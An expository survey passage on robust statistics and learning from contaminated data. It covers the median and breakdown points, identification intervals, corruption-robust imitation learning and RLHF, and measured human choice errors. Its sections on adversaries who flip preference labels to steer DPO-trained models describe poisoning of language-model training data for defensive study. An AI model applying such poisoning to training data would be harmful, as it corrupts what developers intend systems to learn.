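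The saboteur does more damage here by choosing which records to replace, and seeing the list first adds almost nothing. Someone who knew only that 73.1% of the choices would be As could plan to turn about one A in seven into a B, with nearly the same result. Blanc and Valiant prove something similar for statistical problems in general. If a method can withstand an adversary who commits in advance, it can also withstand one who sees the data, provided that the analyst collects a larger sample and applies the method to a random part of it. The larger sample may be impractical, since their bound on its size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. The theorem compares adversaries who can make the same kinds of changes, so it doesn't show that strong contamination is equivalent to Huber's mixture.

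### Why the mean fails and the median survives

Suppose 1,000 drivers state how many dollars they would pay to avoid a traffic jam, and one of them enters 1,000,000 by mistake. That answer raises the mean by about $1,000. A larger typo would raise it further, and there is no limit to how far a single typo could raise it.

The median, which is the middle answer in order of size, barely moves. The mistaken answer counts as one answer above the middle, just as it would if it were $50. Because an answer's size makes no difference once it is past the middle, an adversary needs many bad records to move the median far.

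*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) works out the largest possible error for clean data that follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the bad records far out on one side, say the right. Only clean records then lie to the left of the median m, and they must make up half of all the data:

(1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½

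Here Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m. Solving for m gives

m = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

At ε = 0.1, the median is off by at most 0.14 standard deviations, and at ε = 0.3 by at most 0.57. For small ε, the worst-case error is about 1.25ε standard deviations.

No other method can guarantee a smaller error. If one clean population is centred on 0 and another on 2m, an adversary can add bad records to each until the two mixtures are identical. The density of the shared mixture at each point is (1 − ε) times the higher of the two bell curves. The left-hand curve is higher to the left of the midpoint m and contributes (1 − ε)Φ(m), which is one half. The right-hand curve contributes the other half, so the total probability is 1. Since both populations can produce the same data, any estimate must be wrong by at least m for one of them. At ε = 0.1, the two centres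 are 0.28 standard deviations apart.

More data does not remove the error from contamination, because a larger sample still comes from the same mixture of good and contaminated data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) gives the median's error as roughly 1/√n + ε, where n is the number of measurements. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. At ε = 0.1, contamination can cause a larger error than chance does once there are more than about 80 measurements.

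When the data are clean, the median needs about 57% more measurements than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. The mean is the value at which the deviations above and below it balance, and Huber's estimator is the value at which they balance after the analyst caps each deviation at a fixed size. At ε = 0.1, the best cap is 1.14 standard deviations. The course notes show that this cap minimises the worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric, while the median minimises the worst-case bias when it is not.

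Capping is also useful when a learner compares reward functions by how probable they make the data. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that a single bad record can spoil such a comparison. Huber showed that the best test between two candidates limits how strongly any one record can favour either. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that some answers are random limits the effect of a careless click in much the same way.

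### The breakdown point

An estimator's *breakdown point* is the largest share of the data that an adversary can replace while the change in the estimate stays bounded. Davies and Gather's *The Breakdown Point* traces the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because replacing a single record can move it any distance. The median of 1,000 measurements can withstand 499 bad ones, just under half.

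Any sensible estimator breaks down once half the data is contaminated. If half of the drivers' answers are near $10 and the other half are near $1,000, either group could be the clean one. An estimate can also become useless before it breaks down. At ε = 0.49, the median's worst-case error is finite but equal to 2.06 standard deviations.

A learner that makes Huber's assumption therefore has to assume that most of its data is reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method for training chatbots on comparisons, gives each comparison its own probability of reporting the rater's true preference. This adds so many unknowns that the method can recover the raters' values only because most comparisons are reliable. A bias that affects every choice leaves no reliable majority, although a large enough ε may still account for the shift the bias causes in the counts.

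### From measurements to choices

A list of As and Bs can't contain an extreme value. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, replacing one of n records changes the average by at most 1/n. Bateni and Dalalyan study this kind of data, using the example of an election poll in which some people hide their true opinion. They prove that no method beats the average by more than a constant factor, even under strong contamination. The average can't fail catastrophically in this setting, but its error still has a floor proportional to ε.

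The median of the list is the majority choice, and an adversary may need far less than half of the data to reverse it. If 73.1% of the clean data are As, Huber contamination can produce a majority of Bs once ε exceeds 31.6%. An adversary who can choose which records to replace needs only 23.1%. A weak preference is easy to reverse, since with a clean share of 55% these thresholds fall to 9.1% and 5%.

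The learner sees the data only after any contamination, so it has to reason backwards. Let q be the observed share of As, p the clean share, and s the share of As among the bad records:

q = (1 − ε)p + εs

The learner can measure q and has assumed a value for ε, but it knows only that s lies between 0 and 1. If all the bad records are As, s = 1 and p is as low as it can be. If they are all Bs, s = 0 and p is as high as it can be. This gives

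(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε)

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived this interval and proved that nothing narrower is possible without more information. They also showed that if an adversary can choose which records to replace, the interval becomes q − ε to q + ε.

In the example, q = 73.1% and ε = 0.1, so the clean share lies between 70.1% and 81.2%. If clean choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, A is better than B by 0.85 to 1.46 units. The interval extends further above 1 than below it, mainly because most of the observed choices are of A, so removing a tenth of the list changes A's share more if those records are all choices of B than if they are all choices of A.

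| Assumed ε | Clean share of As, Huber's mixture | Difference in value, Huber's mixture | Difference in value, chosen replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.7% to 77.0% | 0.93 to 1.21 | 0.76 to 1.27 |
| 10% | 70.1% to 81.2% | 0.85 to 1.46 | 0.54 to 1.59 |
| 20% | 66.4% to 91.4% | 0.68 to 2.36 | 0.12 to 2.60 |
| 30% | 61.6% to 100% | at least 0.47 | at least −0.28 |

At 30% the difference has no upper limit, because the clean demonstrator might always choose A. If the adversary could also choose which records to replace, the learner could no longer determine which option is better.

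Every value in an interval fits the data equally well. Increasing the number of choices from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the effect of chance ten times smaller, but the interval at ε = 0.1 is still 0.61 units wide.

Horowitz and Manski argue that analysts should report the interval instead of a single estimate, since the data can't justify picking one value inside it. A learner that had to give a single estimate could choose the midpoint, 1.16, and be wrong by at most 0.31. But the interval is often more useful for decisions. If A costs 0.5 units more to provide than B, it is worth providing, because the whole interval lies above 0.5. If A costs 1.2 units more, the learner can't determine whether it is worth providing, because 1.2 lies inside the interval, and observing more choices of the same kind won't change that.

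These conclusions don't require any description of the bad records. The same interval covers sabotage, software faults and boredom, in any combination, as long as they affect no more than a share ε of the data. The clean records still need an error model, and a wrong β would rescale every difference in the table.

### Someone has to choose ε

No one can tell from the data alone how much of it is bad. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a list of zeros and ones in which 10% are ones. The clean source might produce ones 10% of the time, or it might produce only zeros and all the ones might be contamination. Similarly, 731 As could come from a clean share of 73.1% and no bad records, or from a clean share of 81.2% and about 100 bad records that are all Bs. Both explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more of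 it can't distinguish them.

An engineer therefore has to set ε from outside knowledge. Horowitz and Manski quote a textbook by Hampel and colleagues, which suggests that 1–10% of records in routine data typically contain gross errors. That range is a weak guide to how often people answer carelessly or dishonestly when they compare chatbot responses. Raising ε from 5% to 20% makes the interval for the difference in value six times as wide.

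A learner can often make a good estimate without knowing ε, for example by taking a median, but it is then hard to tell how far off the estimate might be. Luo and Gao studied this problem for normally distributed measurements when the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%. They looked for the narrowest interval that is reliable at every level of contamination up to that limit. Even when the data are clean, the width of this interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of measurements. Halving the width therefore means raising the sample size to the fourth power, from 1,000 measurements to a trillion, whereas halving an ordinary confidence interval takes only four times as much data.

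The problem gets harder when the analyst estimates many quantities at once. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, show that efficient algorithms can still produce good estimates without knowing ε. But they prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms can't achieve the best possible margin of error, so an analyst who doesn't know ε needs more computing time as well as more data.

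Cho and colleagues identify two situations in which choices are more informative. One is near-unanimity. If all 1,000 choices are As and less than half of the data is bad, the clean source must choose B very rarely, since otherwise some Bs would have appeared. Their formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on how often the clean source chooses B, with 95% confidence.

The other case is when each record contains several choices, such as 20 by the same rater. Raters who choose A 73.1% of the time will pick it about 15 times out of 20, and very rarely fewer than 9 times. A saboteur who picks B all 20 times therefore stands out, but wouldn't if those choices were mixed into an anonymous list. With longer records, we can give a narrower interval without knowing ε. This works only if all the honest raters have the same probability of choosing A, because a rater who sincerely prefers B would look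 just like the saboteur.

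## Learning algorithms that tolerate arbitrary corruption

The median protects an estimate of one number, but a program that learns to walk, drive or answer questions has to set thousands of numbers or more, and a single bad record can shift all of them. Researchers have therefore applied the median, and other ways of ignoring extreme values, to the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a candidate policy or reward function fits a record.

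### Copying a demonstrator from the median batch

*Behavior cloning* copies a demonstrator's policy by maximum likelihood. Each record consists of a situation and the action the demonstrator took there. The loss on a record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to that action. Training minimizes the average loss, so a few absurd records can make the copy much worse. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version less sensitive to such records, Robust Behavior Cloning, and assumes strong contamination with ε below one half.

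Their method builds on a classical estimator, the *median of means*. It shuffles the data into small batches, averages within each batch, and takes the median of those averages. Without batches, the method would estimate the loss on a typical record instead of the average loss, and would give little weight to rare situations with large losses. Larger batches give more accurate averages, but if they are too large, almost every batch contains a bad record.

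Liu and colleagues allow at most 1/(3ε) records per batch, which is three at ε = 0.1. If the bad records are scattered at random, a batch of three is clean with probability 0.9³, or 73%. A batch of ten would be clean only 35% of the time.

The limit also protects against an unlucky shuffle. With 60,000 records and ε = 0.1, 6,000 records are bad and there are 20,000 batches of three. Even if every bad record lands in a different batch, only 30% of the batches contain one. For any ε, the limit keeps that share to a third or less, so the median lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clean batches, whatever the adversary wrote.

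Training uses two copies of the policy, a main copy π and a rival π′, and repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the records into new batches.
2. In each batch, subtract the rival's average loss from the main copy's.
3. Find the batch where this difference is the median.
4. Using only that batch, adjust the main copy to lower the difference and the rival to raise it.

In symbols, with ℓ_j for the average loss in batch j, the goal is

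min over π, max over π′ of median_j (ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′))

The rival can raise the difference only by fitting the data better, which moves it towards the demonstrator's policy. The main copy then has to move the same way. Liu and colleagues use the rival mainly because it makes the method easier to analyse. The four steps are a heuristic and may not find the best solution.

The theory bounds the squared distance between the copy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's by two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of records, as it does for ordinary behavior cloning on clean data. The second is the value of the training objective when training stops. It includes a part proportional to ε, so the error floor from Huber contamination remains.

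Liu and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on three other simulated walkers. With 60,000 records and up to 20% corruption, Robust Behavior Cloning performed almost as well on Hopper as ordinary cloning did on clean data, while ordinary cloning got much worse on the corrupted data. Even when trained on 80,000 records, ordinary cloning still fell short of the demonstrator at 15% corruption.

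The demonstrator was a trained program rather than a person. To corrupt the data, Liu and colleagues picked records at random and either set the actions to the ends of their range, −1 or +1, or drew them uniformly from that range. They chose the extreme values to do as much harm as possible while remaining hard to detect. But the bad actions had no common purpose and occurred in random situations. The batch rule also limits batches to 1/(3 × 0.2) = 1.67 records at 20% corruption, so each batch can hold only one record and there is nothing to average. Above one third corruption, no batch size satisfies the rule.

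Robust Behavior Cloning also counts whatever the demonstrator's own policy produces as clean data, including Alice's stops at the donut shop.

### When a share of the comparisons is corrupt

Similar protection can be applied when learning a reward function from comparisons. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner with a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of attempts at a task. The paper calls its assumption Huber contamination, but it is the strong version, because the attacker sees the data before changing it. The attacker may change the preferences, the descriptions of the attempts, or both.

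Their method estimates the reward function by *trimmed maximum likelihood*. It chooses the reward function and the fraction 1 − ε of the records that together give the highest likelihood, and ignores the other records. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so the program alternates between two easier steps. It keeps the records that its current reward function makes most probable, then fits a new reward function to those records. It stops when the fit barely improves.

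Suppose an attacker changes 100 of the 731 As to Bs in the thousand choices between A and B. The ordinary estimate of the difference in value falls from 1.00 to 0.54. A trimming learner with ε = 0.1 still estimates that A is better, so it treats the Bs as the least probable choices and drops 100 of them. The remaining 631 As and 269 Bs give an estimate of 0.85, which is closer to the original 1.00. But if nobody had altered the choices, the learner would drop 100 genuine Bs and its estimate would be 1.46. Trimming makes a preference look stronger because it treats some ordinary slips as corruption. Trimming works better when the comparisons vary, because a false answer to one question may then conflict with honest answers to others.

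Since the trimmed estimate may be wrong, Mandal and colleagues also keep a set of reward functions that explain the data nearly as well. This set serves the same purpose as Horowitz and Manski's interval. The program then searches for a policy that does well relative to a reference policy, even under the least favourable reward function in the set. If A's advantage over B ranged from 0.85 to 1.46 units across the set, a cautious learner would count on only 0.85.

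How much protection this gives depends on what the comparisons cover. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons between routes involve a toll road. A contamination share of 10% allows 100 bad records, enough to rewrite every answer about tolls while most of the data stays honest. Mandal and colleagues therefore prove different guarantees for different kinds of coverage:

- Under *uniform coverage*, the comparisons vary enough in every feature that the reward could depend on. The loss from corruption is then almost proportional to ε.
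- Under a weaker condition, the comparisons need to cover only the features that matter for judging the policy the learner is trying to match. The guaranteed loss then grows like the fourth root of ε.
- With a further condition on that policy's average features, the guarantee improves to the square root of ε.

If ε falls from 16% to 1%, the guaranteed loss shrinks to about a sixteenth of its size in the first case, half in the second, and a quarter in the third. All three results assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and say that testing corruption in the training of large language models would be interesting but challenging.

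Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several agents, such as cars sharing a road, each with its own reward function. The aim is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Under uniform coverage, the gap from equilibrium is again almost proportional to ε. Without uniform coverage, the data must cover an equilibrium and every way a single agent could depart from it, because the learner has to check that no such departure would benefit that agent. The gap then grows like the square root of ε, and nobody knows whether a better rate is possible.

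Both methods would take an impractical amount of computing, so Nika and colleagues also offer a faster algorithm. It finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions, and still achieves the square-root rate.

### A budget of flipped labels

Flipped labels can also distort what a chatbot learns through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study how to limit the damage if someone has flipped at most K labels. Their defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that would do the most damage if their labels were false, without trying to identify which labels are false.

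This is possible because, in the simple models they analyse, a flip always changes training by the same amount. Let v be the difference in features between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. With DPO's penalty weight set to 1, the record contributes −(1 − p)v to the gradient, the quantity that training follows downhill. A flip reverses v and replaces p with 1 − p, so the contribution becomes pv. The change is

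pv − (−(1 − p)v) = v

The probability p cancels out, so the size of the change depends only on how different the two answers are. The engineer can calculate it before training, without knowing which answer the rater really preferred.

Yang and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts. The first is the information lost by removing honest comparisons, which occurs even without an attack. The second is the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons, where each flip can do no more damage than flipping the most influential remaining comparison. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, gives the most influential comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

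The tests of these defences used 160,000 comparisons from a dataset based on Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They trained a simple model that weighted 384 features of each answer, not a full chatbot. The scores below measure how far its probabilities over 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on the original labels, with zero meaning no difference.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the most influential comparisons | Flips that steer towards a chosen policy |
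|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with a penalty for moving far from the starting point | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips adjusts the loss for a known flip rate, and Yang and colleagues gave it the true rate of 30%. It was the best method when the flips were random, but did much worse than no defence when they were not. The correction relies on flips cancelling out on average, which doesn't happen when they are chosen deliberately.

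Trim-K, by contrast, barely helped with random flips but prevented nearly all the harm when the flips fell on the most influential comparisons. When the flips steered the model towards a chosen policy, Trim-K removed only 42% of them and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The added penalty helped in that case but made the results worse in the other two.

The engineer also has to guess K. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and the defence wastes good data if it is too high. With a budget of 48,000 and no flips, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

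### The cost of C flips in K episodes

The methods so far start with a finished dataset. Other learners keep collecting feedback as they act, so a mistaken reward function affects what they do next. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that makes one attempt at a task in each of K episodes (K now counts episodes, not flips). After each attempt, a person compares it with a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees each honest answer and may flip it, with at most C flips in total.

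*Regret* is the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best policy over all K episodes. If the learner knows how its actions affect the world, then, apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, regret is at most

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

The first term comes from learning from honest but noisy answers. It grows with d, the number of features in the reward function, because there is more to learn. It also grows as κ shrinks, where κ is the lowest slope of the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of preferring one attempt. This is because quite different values produce almost the same answers where the curve is nearly flat. On the Bradley-Terry curve with β = 1, the slope is 0.25 when two attempts are equally good, but only 0.007 when they differ by 5 units.

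Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average result in the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 0.2 gives the average over the worst fifth and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Bad outcomes are harder to learn about than outcomes in general because they are rarer.

The second term is the error that the flips add, and it is proportional to C. It is divided by α instead of √α because a flip may distort the learner's estimate of those bad outcomes, which count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average. At α = 0.2, the error from flips is multiplied by 5, but the error from random noise by only 2.2.

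To keep the harm from false answers proportional to C, the learner limits each answer's influence by giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons, where a false answer does the most damage. It sets the weight before the answer arrives, so the adversary can't change it by flipping that answer. The learner then widens its margin of error to allow for C flips, so the engineer has to supply an upper limit on C.

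Dividing the bound by K gives the average regret per episode:

(d/κ) (1/√(αK) + C/(αK))

If C stays at 100 while K grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the first part shrinks tenfold and the second a hundredfold. But if a constant share f of the answers is false, C equals fK and the second part becomes

df/(κα)

K cancels out, so collecting more answers doesn't improve this part of the bound. An upper bound alone can't prove that the loss persists, but the error floor from Huber contamination shows that no method can always avoid it when the false answers are arbitrary.

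At α = 1, the two parts are equal when C is the square root of K. In 10,000 episodes, that is 100 flips, or 1% of the answers. In 1,000,000 episodes, it is 1,000 flips, or 0.1%. Flips therefore do little harm only if their share of the answers shrinks as the data grows, and people don't make mistakes at a lower rate just because the learner has asked more questions.

A systematic bias weakens the guarantee especially badly. If impatience lowers the share of As from 73.1% to 49%, it changes the count as much as about 241 flips in every 1,000 choices would, and the guarantee may then be worthless. Ni and Lai's full result also includes the obvious limit on regret, the largest possible loss per episode times K, and with a high enough rate of flips this limit is smaller than the bound that depends on corruption.

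Ni and Lai's simulations used far fewer flips. In their main test, 20 of 6,000 answers (0.3%) were flipped. When the learner was given the effects of its actions, its total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that gave every answer the same weight. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret, because it was less cautious. But with 80 flips, its margin of error failed to contain the true reward function throughout the run in all ten trials.

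### Synthetic outliers and human mistakes

Most of these tests used computer-generated errors. Even when the comparisons came from people, as in Yang and colleagues' study, the original labels counted as correct and only the added flips counted as errors. Any bias shared by the original raters would therefore have been part of the target, and a defence that reproduced the target perfectly, including the bias, would have scored zero, the best possible result.

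Researchers still simulate people's mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers, with random mistakes in 10% or 20% of labels and some short-sightedness. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tests a "systematic shift" that moves the affected ratings one step up or down with equal probability. These errors have no common direction, so they are closer to random noise than to Alice's bias.

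Uniform noise can be a good substitute for some human errors. *LARP* (2025), a study of filtering bad data before training, repeated an image-recognition experiment using paid workers' labels, 17% of which were wrong. The results resembled those with uniformly random errors. But naming the object in a picture is unlike judging which of two answers is better, because people mostly agree on what a picture of a truck shows and have no reason to be impatient when labeling it.

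Other tests use errors that are consistent with each other, unlike the scattered outliers in the Hopper experiment. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses 130 demonstrations, 30 of which teach a robot to release an object in the wrong place. However, the study examines how to remove the influence of these demonstrations after someone has identified them, which is much easier than learning from the mixture without knowing which ones are wrong.

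Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, simulated raters with a bias towards shorter answers by flipping labels according to length. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr. DPO, a method designed to resist noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons that are hard for the model to fit. Yang and colleagues point out that this can backfire if the false labels are easy to fit. A preference for short answers is a simple rule, so a model can learn it quickly, and honest preferences for longer answers then become the outliers. Cho, Kim and Kim's own method did better. It gives less weight to comparisons whose fit worsens sharply after a small change to the model, without assuming anything about how often labels are wrong.

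Human error rates also vary too much for one contamination fraction to suit every task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports far higher rates in two datasets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand handling a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the labels contradicted the simulator's reward function, and in the other, 55% did. Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes, because people may have judged the movements by a different standard. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, and a learner that assumes most of its labels are correct would tend to learn the opposite of the intended reward.

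## What human error looks like when it is measured

Raters disagreed with the simulated robot hand's reward function more often than random guessing would have, but they may have been judging by a different standard. Psychologists and economists avoid this ambiguity by setting tasks with a known right answer, such as finding the slot machine that pays more. They can then check whether people repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, whether they stop making it when the stakes are higher, and whether other people make it too.

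### Three tests

Suppose a demonstrator answers 1,000 different questions, each with an option A worth 1 unit more than option B, and chooses A 73.1% of the time. We then ask all the questions again. If the errors are Boltzmann noise with β = 1, each answer is an independent draw, so the two answers to a question will disagree 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39% of the time, and both will be wrong 7% of the time. If something in the questions, such as confusing wording, causes every error, the demonstrator will repeat every answer and be wrong both times on 27% of the questions.

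Doubling every reward cuts Boltzmann errors from 26.9% to 11.9% and leaves epsilon-greedy errors unchanged. It can also make errors caused by a bias more frequent. Say A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, but the demonstrator gives A only half its value because it comes later. The demonstrator then values A at 1.5 and, with Boltzmann noise, picks B 62% of the time. Doubling the rewards doubles the difference between the demonstrator's values for A and B, which raises B's share to 73%.

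Finally, we could give the same questions to many people. Independent slips rarely lead most of them to the same wrong answer, but a shared bias often does.

| Test | Boltzmann | Epsilon-greedy | Contamination | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question twice | Answers often differ, especially on close questions | Answers sometimes differ | Almost any result | The same mistake tends to return |
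| Raise the stakes | Fewer errors | No change | Almost any result | Errors may persist or grow |
| Compare people | Scattered errors | Scattered errors | Almost any result | Most people err in the same direction |

Huber contamination is hard to refute because it assumes little about the bad records. A test can only show that ε is too low, by finding more errors than the clean source and a share ε of bad records could produce together.

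### The same choice twice

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave people the same choice twice without telling them. University students played short games with two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. In each of the first four rounds, players had to use an assigned machine, so the researchers controlled what each player knew. Players then chose freely, either once or six times. Several minutes later, the same four rounds came up again with the same payouts. The analysis covered the first free choice in each game by 65 students, who each saw about 65 repeated pairs of games.

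Players chose the machine that looked worse more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. With six left, they had a reason to try it, because the information could help them choose later. When a game came up again, they changed their choice less often than the formula 2p(1 − p) predicts for independent noise. They still changed it sometimes, so the payouts they had seen did not fully determine their choices.

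To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which a player chooses the right-hand machine if this total is above zero:

ΔR + wΔI + b + n₁ + n₂

ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, ΔI marks which machine the player knows less about, w is the weight on that information, and b is a general preference for the right-hand side. The noise n₁ is the same in both copies of a game, while n₂ is new each time. The repeatable part, n₁, accounted for about 14% of the noise variance (95% interval 5% to 29%), so up to 86% was random.

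That 86% is an upper limit, because anything that differed between the two copies counted as random, including where players looked, whether they fidgeted and what they remembered from earlier games. In simulations, the method also recovered only 68% of the true size of the repeatable noise. If it underestimated the students' repeatable noise by the same proportion, the repeatable share would be about a quarter.

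The 14% also leaves out the most systematic errors. A player who always favours the right-hand machine has a larger b but not a larger n₁, because n₁ averages to zero across games. And some of the variability was probably useful exploration, so the split between n₁ and n₂ does not measure what share of human mistakes is systematic.

In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden patterns in a much larger collection of these games, with 1,392 players and about 1.27 million trials. Neural networks predicted the choices better than the traditional model did, but players with many choices left were still harder to predict than players with few. The extra variability is therefore probably not just a pattern that simple models miss, though it could have causes that the data doesn't record.

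### Errors made while learning

Noise can also enter before the choice, while people are learning what the options are worth. Someone who slightly misjudges each payout ends up with a wrong estimate, and may then pick the worse machine because they believe it is better. An observer who assumes perfect learning would mistake this choice for exploration.

When payouts keep changing, imprecise learning can explain most of the choices that seem to go against what people have learned. If people see what both options paid, they have no reason to explore, but they still sometimes pick the option that an exact learner would rate lower. A model with imprecise learning and no noise at the moment of choice explains their behaviour better than one that adds Boltzmann noise. If people see only the payout of the option they chose, their behaviour shows noise in both learning and choice.

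One kind of error can also increase while the other decreases. In one of the three versions of a task in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other two. A single β would combine these changes. It would also treat errors as independent, although a wrong estimate can affect several choices in a row before new evidence corrects it.

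### Raising the stakes

The Boltzmann rule's main prediction, that people make more errors when options are closer in value, holds up well in simple tasks. People asked which of two sounds is louder make more mistakes when the sounds are close in volume. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, found a similar gradual increase in errors in economic choices. Their result is more convincing because they used questions with objectively correct answers. Researchers who instead estimate people's values by fitting the Boltzmann rule will tend to find more errors in close choices even if people don't behave that way, because the rule assumes it.

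Some errors remain even when the options are far apart. Psychologists call these *lapses* and often attribute them to guessing when a person isn't paying attention. The random-choice rate η describes such errors well if the guesses are uniform. But Pisupati and Chartarifsky-Lynn (2021) note that people may guess according to what they already believe. A rater who expects the first of two answers to be better might choose it whenever their attention wanders, and those guesses would not cancel out.

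Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether large payments would remove four well-known biases in 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The biases were *base-rate neglect* (ignoring how common something is when judging its probability), *anchoring* (staying too close to a number one has just seen), failing to reason through what would follow in different circumstances, and trusting a first intuition. The highest payments were 100 times the standard laboratory ones and more than a monthly income. Students who could earn that much took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better.

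If these errors were Boltzmann noise and students valued money in proportion to its amount, multiplying the stakes by 100 would have removed nearly all of them. Even a student who was wrong 49% of the time would then be wrong about 2% of the time.

An epsilon-greedy model does predict an error rate that doesn't depend on the stakes, but it also predicts that wrong answers will be spread evenly, and they often aren't. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people who get its price wrong say 10 cents.

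### Mistakes that people share

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented many errors of this kind. In 1983 they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the more detailed description can't be more likely.

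*Loss aversion* means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people typically give a loss about 2.25 times as much weight, which would lead them to refuse a coin toss that could win them $200 or lose them $100. People under an *illusion of control* act as if they could influence chance. In Ellen Langer's 1975 study, people who had picked their own $1 lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to give it up, compared with $1.96 for people who had been handed one. Later studies have not always found this effect. *Present focus*, which leads Alice into the donut shop, recurs in the same way.

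Some of these are more clearly mistakes than others. The conjunction fallacy breaks a rule of probability, whatever a person values. But losing $100 may hurt more than winning $100 pleases, and if so, part of loss aversion belongs in the reward function. Experiments on choices alone cannot determine how much.

Boltzmann noise can't explain some of the patterns people share in their choices, whatever they value. In a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of people chose a certain prize of 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, many people switched, and only 35% chose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000.

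If someone weighs each prize by its probability, dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in value by four, but doesn't change which option is better. Boltzmann noise could therefore lower the 80% to 59%, but not below half. A learner that assumed Huber contamination instead would have to treat at least 30% of the answers as bad.

People also differ in how much noise and bias they show. In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, Eissa, Gold and colleagues asked 201 online workers to judge which of two jars a few coloured balls came from. In the hardest uneven version, the rarer colour made up 20% of one jar and 10% of the other. Plotting a person's choices against the strength of the evidence gives an S-shaped curve. Noise flattens the curve, and bias shifts it sideways.

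Some people combined the evidence almost correctly but gave the rarer colour the wrong weight, so they consistently erred in one direction. Others used simple rules, and their answers were less biased but more scattered. A learner that pools everyone's answers may mistake biases in opposite directions for noise.

### A three-point shift among raters

Pooling raters' answers does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a small shared bias could affect a chatbot, using illustrative numbers for the effect of stress on raters, which has not been measured. If stress affects 20% of the answers and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response in those cases, that response's overall share rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

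A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula would have scored the two responses equally without the shift. The shift raises the comforting response's score above the other's by 0.12, the natural logarithm of 0.53/0.47. Near 50%, each percentage point adds about 0.04 to the difference in score. The same 3-point shift from 90% to 93% would add 0.39, because under the formula each point corresponds to a larger difference in score as the preference moves further from 50%.

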